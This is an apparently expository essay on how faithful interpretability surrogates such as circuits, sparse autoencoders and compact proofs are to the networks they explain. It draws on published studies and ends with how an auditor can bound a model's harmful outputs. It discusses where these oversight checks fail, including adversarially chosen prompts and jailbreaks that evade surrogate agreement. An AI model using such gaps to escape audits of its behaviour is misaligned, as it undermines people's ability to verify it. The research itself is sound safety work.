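Causal scrubbing mainly checks replacements that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. If the second layer uses $e$ and $f$ only to determine whether $a$ and $b$ differ, a researcher can replace them with their values from any other input that has the same answer. She makes all the replacements the explanation allows and measures how much of the network's performance remains. If she wrongly believed that the network computes its output directly from the inputs, she could replace $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ with values from random inputs, and the output would match the original only 62.5% of the time. But an explanation that allows no replacements passes perfectly because the researcher never changes anything, so a high score is impressive only if the explanation allows many replacements.

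*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) expresses causal scrubbing, patching, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in one formal language, and defines faithfulness as a matter of degree. A graded definition is useful because researchers who study large networks can in practice aim only for approximate causal abstraction, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes.

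### The choice of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly insignificant details of the ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

Suppose a researcher claims that $e$ and $f$ form the circuit in the four-input network that detects whether $a$ and $b$ differ. To test this, she keeps $e$, $f$ and the output unit, and ablates $g$ and $h$.

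| What replaces $g$ and $h$ | Output if $a$ and $b$ differ | Output if $a$ and $b$ are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Averages over all inputs | 0.5 | 0 |
| Values from an input where $c$ and $d$ differ | 1 | 0 |

The circuit appears to fail completely when $g$ and $h$ are replaced with zeros, work at half strength with averages, and work perfectly with patched values. The output unit responds only when both pairs differ. Setting $g$ and $h$ to zero sends it the same signal as when $c$ and $d$ are equal, so it never responds.

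One can reply that these results test different claims. If the claim is that $e$ and $f$ determine the output whenever $c$ and $d$ differ, only the last row tests it. Miller and colleagues themselves ask researchers to be clearer about what they claim for a circuit. This reply works if the researcher chooses the ablation before seeing the results. If she tries several and reports the best, her score will partly reflect that selection. An auditor who plans to disable part of a network should test the circuit with the same method, since a circuit that works when she patches the other components may fail when she sets them to zero.

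### When several explanations pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the deeper objection that several incompatible explanations can pass the same test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that analysed the same model of an algorithmic task. Both teams' explanations appeared valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

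Wu and colleagues discuss a small network that shows how this can happen. It copies its input $x$ using three hidden units with values $x$, 0 and $x$. Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The third unit alone seems to determine the output. If the input is 1 and we replace the third unit's value with its value for an input of 5, the output becomes 5, as expected.

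Now suppose we exchange only the part of the activation along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which leaves the third unit unchanged. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This direction also passes the test perfectly, though the first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always 0 in normal use. Setting both units to 0 would leave the output unchanged, but setting the third to 0 would change it. A different intervention can therefore distinguish between explanations that both pass this test.

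The earlier study called such directions illusions. Wu and colleagues reply that the directions reflect how the network really represents information, and that the study's definition would also reject the third unit, which everyone agrees does the copying. They accept that one network can have more than one valid abstraction. An auditor doesn't need to choose between two explanations that agree about every change she might make.

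If explanations disagree, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest comparing their other merits. They give particular weight to whether an explanation is simple, whether it predicts data that weren't available when it was proposed, and whether it is hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would give a better balance of accuracy and simplicity. They treat these merits as signs of truth, not proof.

However, a researcher who prefers the explanation with fewer active parts can choose the wrong one. When the four-input network outputs 1, the four-unit shortcut explains the output with one active unit, but the network itself uses three. Setting $e$ to 0 would reveal the mistake, because only the two-step explanation predicts that the output will fall.

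## Does fidelity measured on some inputs hold on others?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change, from semantic shift, where the right answer to the same input changes. For a surrogate, the right answer is whatever the network outputs, and a network with fixed weights always gives the same probabilities for the same input. So unless someone retrains the network, only a change in the inputs can lower the surrogate's fidelity.

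Companies retrain their networks, for example to turn a model that continues text into a chatbot. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduces autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. Because the chat models have been retrained, it also offers a second version of every autoencoder, fine-tuned for them. The experiments below keep the network fixed and change only the inputs.

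### Brackets and computer code

In an early systematic test, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2024) trained small transformers, simplified their attention heads, and compared the simplified networks with the originals on familiar and new kinds of input.

An attention head computes two vectors for each token, a query and a key, and each token draws most on the tokens whose keys best match its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this computation in three ways. In the first, they ran 1,000 training sequences through the network and kept only the directions along which the queries and keys varied most. In the second, they clustered the queries and keys and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. In the third, which needs no data, they made each token draw only on its single best match.

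In one task, the network had to predict the next closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. After "([]", for instance, the only valid closing bracket is ")". The original network was perfect on familiar nesting patterns, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting than it had seen in training.

With four of its 32 dimensions left, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns it deviated considerably, although the original still got them right. The strongest directions encoded coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These facts are often enough to find the matching bracket in an easy sequence, but harder sequences require the exact depth, which the simplified network represented less precisely.

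The familiar patterns were an unusually easy test because they were much shorter than typical training sequences. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences the same way as the training data, the results were nearly identical to those for long new patterns. The simplified network could therefore fail even on inputs drawn the same way as the training data.

The third simplification matched the original network everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. An auditor who trusted it would therefore overestimate what the network can do, rather than underestimate it as with the first two.

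For a more realistic task, Friedman and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured agreement only on characters the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages. The worst case was a head that helps copy words from earlier in the function. When they kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for an unfamiliar language. The drop was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on neighbouring characters.

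However, agreement didn't fall on Java functions with deeper nesting, or in a separate task where the network had to use a known verb in new combinations. The networks were small and only one part was simplified at a time, so we can't infer from these figures how much agreement would fall for a surrogate of a whole language model.

### Circuits on variants of a task

Later work on larger models has mostly found the same problem. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four simple tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

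In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full model's preference for the correct answer, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The model apparently handles the two kinds of question partly by different means, even though a person would call them the same task.

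Mixing the data raises fidelity but makes the explanation less clear. Rai and colleagues found a single circuit for an equal mixture of box questions and additions. It scored 0.70 on the boxes and 0.92 on the additions, at least as well as circuits found for each task separately. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks need different mechanisms. The mixed circuit combined these mechanisms, which cannot be seen from its scores alone.

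*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It identifies a circuit that language models use to answer questions from a supplied text. Ablating this circuit reduced accuracy on three other question-answering datasets more than ablating a random circuit did. The circuit therefore matters on those datasets, but the test doesn't show that it could reproduce the models' answers there by itself.

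### Autoencoders and transcoders on new text

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions that matter in its training text, and other text may use different ones. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, work out the cost for a simplified surrogate that keeps $r$ directions and drops the rest. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto those directions, $\Pi^*$ the projection onto the best $r$ directions for the new inputs, and $L$ the average squared length that a projection loses on the new inputs. Then

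$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi) - L(\Pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2, \qquad \Delta = \|\Pi - \Pi^*\|_F,$$

where $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the mean squared activations along the principal directions of the new inputs.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with a mean square of 9 along one direction and 1 along the other. A surrogate that keeps only the stronger direction loses 1/10 of the total mean square. If new inputs have the same two strengths but the directions have turned by 30 degrees, then $\Delta^2 = 2\sin^2 30° = 0.5$, both limits equal 2, and the surrogate loses 3/10, three times as much as before. A researcher can compute these limits only with activations from the new inputs.

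Lim and colleagues propose a repair that uses about 2,000 activations from the new inputs. It turns the surrogate's output directions towards those the new activations use, then refits them. They tested it on recent web text, financial filings and prompts designed to elicit false statements. On the false-statement prompts, substituting a transcoder's output into GPT-2 changed the loss by 0.047 before the repair and by 0.001 after it. A transcoder trained from scratch on the new data did worse than both, changing the loss by 0.276.

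The benefit was much smaller on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the change in loss for an autoencoder fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. The main comparisons also lack scores on the original kind of text, so they measure how much the repair helped but not how much the shift had reduced fidelity.

Matching the directions isn't enough either. When Lim and colleagues rotated the directions without refitting them, $\Delta$ fell to zero, but removing the 32 most important features affected GPT-2's answers much less than before (a score of 0.44 instead of 0.74). The surrogate's features now covered the right space but were worse at identifying what drove the answers.

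*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested autoencoder features by training simple classifiers on them to detect properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. These classifiers often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

### A circuit that corrects the network's mistakes

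Fidelity can also differ between inputs of the same kind. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits separately on the prompts that a network answers correctly and those it gets wrong. Their main example is the task about Mary and John. On about 0.9% of prompts, GPT-2 small gets this task wrong by predicting that John gave the milk to "John".

One of the circuits tested came from ACDC, a program that removes connections as long as the network's output probabilities hardly change. With the rest of the network replaced by averages, the circuit reproduced 98.7% of the network's correct answers but only 9.3% of its errors. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct name on the other 90.7% of the prompts that the network got wrong. Random guessing would have reproduced about half the errors. ACDC doesn't use the correct answers,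 so it did not directly select for a circuit that corrects the network.

An average conceals this almost completely. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the network's answers are wrong, the overall agreement is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 98.7\% + \varepsilon \times 9.3\%.$$

| Share of answers that are wrong | Overall agreement | If the circuit reproduced no errors | If it reproduced every error |
|---|---|---|---|
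| 0.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 80.8% | 79.0% | 99.0% |

When 95% of answers are correct, the circuit's overall agreement is about 94%, which seems respectable. At GPT-2's actual error rate, reproducing all of the errors instead of none would raise overall agreement by less than one percentage point.

A network's errors are often close calls, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the network was equally undecided. This removed the gap in fidelity on some multiple-choice science questions but not on the Mary and John task, where a circuit that researchers had built by hand still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

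Circuits don't always do worse on errors. In a task about documenting computer code, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. But you can't tell from the average whether a particular circuit does worse on errors.

### What the remedies gained and cost

Circuits can reproduce errors less well than correct answers even when errors are common. In one set of science questions for Gemma 2 2B, 38.4% of the prompts were errors, and a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but 54.4% of the errors. Rarity might explain the gap in the Mary and John task, where only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find circuits were errors, but it doesn't explain this one.

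Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies on the Mary and John task. The last column combines the two rates at GPT-2's actual error rate.

| Circuit and remedy | Errors reproduced | Correct answers reproduced | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC: give errors half the weight in the search | 9.3% → 37.0% | 98.7% → 91.0% | 97.9% → 90.5% |
| ACDC: search on 500 errors and 500 correct answers | 9.3% → 44.2% | 98.7% → 91.4% | 97.9% → 91.0% |
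| Hand-built: patch in values from other prompts instead of averages | 15.2% → 40.6% | 99.5% → 91.2% | 98.8% → 90.8% |
| Hand-built: use learned constants instead of averages | 15.2% → 10.0% | 99.5% → about 100% | 98.8% → 99.2% |
| Hand-built: add 63 components | 14.2% → 75.1% | 99.3% → 98.9% | 98.6% → 98.7% |

A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would choose the learned constants, which reproduced the fewest errors. She would reject the first three remedies and see hardly any benefit from the added components, even though they recovered most of the errors.

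Enlarging the circuit worked best, but it raised the number of components from 26 to 89, so there is much more to explain. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost 106 correct answers. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 percentage points, above the limit of 0.5 the researchers had set.

Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Raising the repeated name's score by a fixed amount reproduced only 20%, with the same loss of correct answers. The researchers also tried taking the replacement values from prompts that the network had got wrong. This reproduced errors too, but raising the repeated name's score by a fixed amount did at least as well, so the gain may only reflect a general bias towards the wrong name.

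The larger circuit also helped to explain the network's mistakes. When a sentence about Sara and Courtney ended with "Courtney gave a bone to", the network predicted "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The added components took information from the object word, here "bone". Replacing that information with information from "snack" restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit had left out the object word's influence because the task seemed to be only about names.

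### Rare, unusual and deliberately chosen inputs

An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour is mostly interested in rare requests, unfamiliar situations and prompts written to make the model misbehave. Training a surrogate gives such inputs little weight. Omitting a feature of strength $s$ that is active on a share $p$ of tokens raises an autoencoder's average squared error by roughly $ps^2$. A feature that appears once in a million tokens must therefore be about 32 times as strong as one that appears once in a thousand to be equally worth learning.

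Researchers can also leave important inputs out of the scoring. Ameisen and colleagues, and later Zhuo and colleagues, did this when they kept only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

People who attack a model choose their prompts deliberately. If someone tested only prompts that made GPT-2 choose the wrong name, the same ACDC circuit's agreement with GPT-2 would drop from 98% to about 9%, assuming those errors resembled the ones in the original test. Anthropic's researchers were also working with an unusual input, a garbled request, when they couldn't trace the model's refusal past the error nodes.

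A surrogate can give some warning that an input is outside its validation domain. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 on stories without typing errors and then added errors to new stories. With a typo in every word, an autoencoder needed nearly 30% more features to describe the network's activations, and its residual was often larger as well. They combine both signs in one score,

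$$\frac{\|h - \hat h\|^2}{m} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i},$$

where $m$ is the median squared residual on the training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature that is active on 10% of examples adds 2.2 per unit of strength, and one active on 0.1% adds 6.9. Suresh and colleagues report that successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, also stand out as unusual.

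*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a system that falls back on the unmodified image model when its autoencoder leaves too much variance unexplained for an image. This protects the system's accuracy. An auditor can use the same rule to discard unreliable explanations, but she then has no explanation for the images that the autoencoder fits badly.

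## Can the error of an explanation be proved instead of sampled?

Unlike a slow simulation, a neural network runs quickly, so an interpretability researcher can measure a surrogate's output error on any input she chooses. But she can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts. To be certain about the error on untested prompts, she needs a proof. The limit that Koriche and colleagues derived for a single explanation doesn't provide that certainty, because it depends on an average error that in practice is estimated from samples.

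### Adding up the errors of the layers

The obvious proof follows the error through the network one layer at a time. Let $x_l$ be the network's activations after layer $l$, $s_l$ the surrogate's version of them, and $f_l$ the layer itself, so that $x_l = f_l(x_{l-1})$. Then

$$\|x_l - s_l\| \;\le\; \|f_l(x_{l-1}) - f_l(s_{l-1})\| + \|f_l(s_{l-1}) - s_l\| \;\le\; K_l\,\|x_{l-1} - s_{l-1}\| + \delta_l.$$

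Here $\delta_l$ is the largest new error at layer $l$, and $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify the difference between two inputs.

If each of ten layers adds an error of 0.01 and can double the error it receives, the bound after successive layers is 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and so on, up to 10.23 at the output. That is more than a thousand times the error of any single layer. The result depends far more on the magnification than on the quality of the surrogate:

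| Magnification per layer | Bound after 10 layers | Bound after 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 10.23 | 687 million |

A factor of 2 isn't extreme for a transformer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if a change in the layer's input can change its output by the same amount, the sum can change by twice as much.

A large magnification loosens this bound, just as a small stability constant loosens the reduced-basis bound. Engineers can sometimes get a good constant from the physics. But ordinary training doesn't aim for a small magnification, and the one computed from the weights may be so large that the bound is useless.

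The true error is usually much smaller than the bound. It would reach 10.23 only if, at every layer, it pointed in exactly the direction that the next layer magnifies most. A useful proof has to rule this out, which requires using more of the network's structure than one number per layer.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) takes that structure from an explanation of the network and turns the explanation into a proof that the network answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly. The proof combines a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are, so a wrong explanation leads to a low number but never to a false claim.

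Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, but researchers call such a bound vacuous. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than running every input, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it needs.

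The proof must account for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues give those parts the values that would most reduce the network's accuracy, rather than zeros or averages, and call this pessimal ablation. If the network still answers correctly with the worst values in some range, it also does so with any others in that range, so this method avoids the arbitrary choice of ablation that affects a circuit's faithfulness score.

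They tested the method on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer. The task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

In this explanation, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, then 50 gets about 78% of their combined weight. The order in which the numbers appear hardly matters.

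This structure allows shorter proofs. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't harm the network's accuracy more than the worst of them could alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To shorten it further, Gross and colleagues group together all numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful one is present. They can also replace the matrix of attention scores with a simpler one that depends only on the size of each number, and bound the difference between the two.

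| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

The explanation predicts that the network will output the largest number, which is the correct answer, so each figure in the last column is also a lower bound on how often the network agrees with the explanation. The proof that reaches 70.2% leaves the other 29.8% of inputs undecided, and the networks may be correct on those too.

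The bound also depends on how skilfully the researcher does the algebra. Suppose one part of a network contributes $-y$ to a score and another contributes $y + z$, with $y$ between 0 and 10 and $z$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The total is $z$, which is never below $-0.1$. But a proof that minimizes each part separately gets $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$, because it allows $y$ to be 10 in one part and 0 in the other. Moving the average of the second part, which is $y$, into the first part makes the $y$ terms cancel. Without this step, the proof that reaches 70.2% would reach only 34.9% with roughly the same number of operations.

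### Noise without structure

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is almost entirely one simple pattern, a preference for larger numbers, which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. In networks where this pattern was more dominant, the explanation was more accurate, so even proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds.

Gross and colleagues tried to save more work by simplifying each of the four matrices separately. The errors were small, but even in this one-layer network, assuming they combined in the worst way gave a bound on the total error that was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

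For example, if 100 errors are each 0.01 or −0.01, with random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but it would be 1 if all the signs agreed. Proving that the errors largely cancel requires checking them individually, which is the work the short proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a network don't reinforce one another. If they are right, a researcher could have an excellent explanation of all of a network's systematic behavior and still be unable to prove much about its output.

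### Proofs for networks with an MLP layer

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to networks with MLP layers in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Earlier explanations had described what the MLP layer computes without showing how. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons together approximate an integral, much as narrow rectangles approximate the area under a curve, and they used this to bound the error without trying every pair of numbers.

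*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) returned to the task that had led two research teams to inconsistent explanations. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Their proof is an example of a surrogate with an error bound. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and compute its margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds every other score. They then bound how much the real network's margin can differ. If the idealised margin is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also be correct. If the difference could be 6, the bound doesn't establish whether the real network is correct on that input. The proved accuracy is the share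 of inputs for which the idealised margin is larger than the possible difference.

In Wu and colleagues' own explanation, each rearrangement of the objects corresponds to a reshuffling of a small set of learned vectors. Because of its symmetry, an idealised network built this way has the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, so one run is enough to find it. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. One of the earlier explanations, in which neurons give the same value to whole families of rearrangements, gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

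For about half the networks, the new explanation also gave 0%. When Wu and colleagues examined these failed attempts at proof, they found that the explanation was incomplete and that 45 of the 100 networks really did differ from it. In some, for example, a vector varied during the calculation when it should have stayed the same.

Interventions on the network might not have revealed this. Wu and colleagues repeated another team's interventions on a network for which that team's explanation could not be true, and the results still went in the direction it predicted. But a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation. The explanation that always failed describes some real properties of the neurons, and a less pessimistic proof might have made better use of them.

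### Can a sparse surrogate supply the proof?

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The proof uses the layer-by-layer inequality above, with the crosscoder's reconstructions as the surrogate activations. The researcher then has to bound the new error at each layer without running the layer on every combination of features.

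Combinations of features matter because a neuron acts on the sum of their contributions. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −2. Together they produce $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2) = 1$, but adding up their separate effects gives $3 + 0 = 3$. The proof keeps only the largest contribution to each neuron and counts the size of all the others as possible error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest contribution made up only about 30% of the total size, so the other 70% counted as possible error.

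Training with a penalty on all but the largest contribution raised that contribution's share to 80%, but also increased the reconstruction loss by about 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the largest contribution at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's loss recovered in one layer, compared with 10% without a penalty. The stronger penalty roughly halved the loss recovered in that layer when all the features were kept, so a surrogate that is easier to prove things about can also match the network less closely.

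The experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The method also lacks a complete treatment of attention and the network's rescaling steps. The loss recovered from the crosscoder's full reconstruction was above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. This limits how much better algebra can improve the bounds, because no valid proof can show a closer match than exists.

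### Verifying a circuit next to its network

A proof can be easier if it covers only inputs close to a chosen example. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in image networks that provably stay within a tolerance of the full network throughout such a region. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for the correct class of image $x$, and let $g_a(x)$ be the circuit's score when the components outside it are fixed at the values $a$. A circuit is input-robust around $x$ if

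$$|g_a(z) - f(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every image } z \text{ with } \max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Each pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, and in these experiments $a$ is always zero. A circuit is patching-robust if

$$|g_{a(z)}(x) - f(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every such } z,$$

where $a(z)$ contains the values that the outside components take when the network receives $z$. Here the circuit's own input stays the same and the patched values vary.

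To check either condition, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network and give it to a verifier, a program that tries to prove limits on a network's output. Checking them together can give tighter limits on their difference than checking each separately. Suppose the network computes $x$ and the circuit computes $0.9x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Separate limits would allow a difference of 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 in the network and 0 in the circuit. Because both receive the same $x$, the real difference is at most 0.1. The verifier can also split the region into cases according to which ReLU neurons are on or off. The network is linear within each case, so the limits become much tighter than a general magnification factor would allow.

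The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the condition. Hadad and colleagues compared this with an ordinary search that only measures the difference on example images. They then used the verifier to check how many of the circuits found by the ordinary search met the same condition. The components were neurons in the digit network and filters (detectors for small visual patterns) in the others. $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ varied between experiments.

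| Network | Condition | $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Components in certified circuit | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Input | 0.01 | 2 | 15.8 of 34 | 19% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | Input | 0.001 | 5 | 29.6 of 48 | 28% | 17 min |
| Animals and vehicles | Input | 0.015 | 2 | 19.2 of 72 | 47% | 50 min |
| Runway position | Input | 0.005 | 0.92 | 6.8 of 8 | 10% | 3 min |
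| Handwritten digits | Patching | 0.01 | 0.5 | 17.0 of 34 | 58% | 12 min |
| Traffic signs | Patching | 0.005 | 2 | 34.3 of 48 | 38% | 48 min |
| Animals and vehicles | Patching | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.6 of 72 | 46% | 90 min |
| Runway position | Patching | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.4 of 8 | 57% | 3 min |

For patching, the table shows ordinary circuits found by setting the other components to zero. Ordinary circuits found by setting them to average values instead passed in 33% to 63% of cases. The ordinary searches took less than half a second. All the certified circuits passed by construction, because the search never removes a component without a proof.

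The ordinary search used only three images for each circuit, which made its task hard. A search that also tested many altered versions of those images might have found circuits that passed more often. Hadad and colleagues also left out cases that the verifier couldn't decide in time. These made up at most 5% of cases for input robustness but reached 31% for patching on images of animals and vehicles.

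The guarantee also allows a certified circuit to choose a different traffic sign from the network. With $\delta = 5$, the circuit's score for the correct sign can differ from the network's by 5 logits, enough to change the odds against another sign by a factor of about 150. In another experiment on digits, the circuit had to keep at least half of the network's lead for the winning digit over the runner-up. This time 73% of the ordinary circuits passed, and the certified circuits had about 12 neurons instead of 5.

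All the classification circuits came from images that the network had classified correctly, so they could still explain its mistakes poorly, as some circuits for the Mary and John task did.

Larger regions also need larger circuits. In the digit network, the circuit needed an average of 14.5 of the 34 neurons for a region with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and 28.8 for one with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A circuit that includes most of the network explains little, even with a proof. The patching circuits for animals and vehicles have the same problem, since they kept 91% of the filters.

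Removing components one at a time may also leave a circuit larger than necessary. Suppose a circuit adds three components with values $y$, $x$ and $-x$, and its output should be $y$. Removing either of the last two breaks it, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with one component. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of activations from two inputs could also be produced by a single input. Real networks may not satisfy the last condition.

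### The largest models so far, and the case for going further

Based on its published layer sizes, the traffic-sign classifier has about 273,000 parameters, making it the largest of these networks with a certified circuit for its final output. Its guarantee covers only images almost indistinguishable from the chosen ones. The guarantees for the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers cover every possible input, but each of these transformers has only about 8,300 parameters. For the model with 33 million parameters, the informative bounds cover only a single layer. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that researchers explain with transcoders, has about 30,000 times as many parameters as the traffic-sign classifier.

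Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve, since any better verifier can replace the current one. Automation would also help, because a procedure that turns crosscoders into proofs could apply to any model with a crosscoder, and researchers wouldn't have to write a new proof for each task. There is also some evidence that the surrogate's side of the problem doesn't get worse in larger models. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, concentrating each neuron's input on one feature worsened reconstruction by a similar amount in models whose sizes differed by a factor of up to about a thousand. That result doesn't show that the bounds would be informative, though.

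The main obstacle may be the difficulty of each check rather than the number of checks. Hadad and colleagues also describe a search in which the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, though it produces larger circuits. But each check becomes harder as the network grows. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so in the worst case the time is likely to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Faster verifiers use looser bounds, which can become useless after many layers for the same reason as the bound of 10.23.

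Language models present two further difficulties. A natural way to define small changes to an image is to alter every pixel slightly. Prompts have no equally natural definition, because changing one letter, such as turning "not" into "now", can change the meaning considerably. Compact proofs also need a precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most questions people ask a chatbot. Proving that the network agrees with its surrogate would not require a definition of correctness, but the proof would still have to deal with the unstructured noise.

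Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs as a test of explanations because such proofs reward explanations that are both accurate and simple. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise.

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead of bounding the worst case. For the 100 errors above, a researcher could assume that the signs are independent and predict a total of about 0.1 instead of 1. This estimate could remain useful in a deep network, but it would not be a bound. If some input gives all the errors the same sign, someone searching for it could find a total of 1.

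## What can an audit conclude from a surrogate?

Compact proofs and certified circuits don't yet cover whole language models, so an auditor of a large model has to rely on measured agreement between the surrogate and the network. If she studies the surrogate thoroughly and never finds it doing anything harmful, how much she can conclude about the network depends on how often the two disagree.

### From agreement to a limit on harm

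Let $d$ be the probability that the network $f$ and the surrogate $g$ give different outputs on an input drawn from some stated distribution. Whenever the network's output is harmful, either the surrogate gives the same harmful output or the two disagree. Therefore

$$P(f \text{ harmful}) \;\le\; P(g \text{ harmful}) + d.$$

If the surrogate is never harmful, the network can be harmful only where the two disagree, which is a share $d$ of inputs. With 98.7% agreement, the highest published rate for a replacement model, the network could be harmful on up to 1.3% of inputs, and with 50% agreement, on up to half. The agreement rate can't give a tighter limit, because the network's answer could be harmful on every input where the two disagree.

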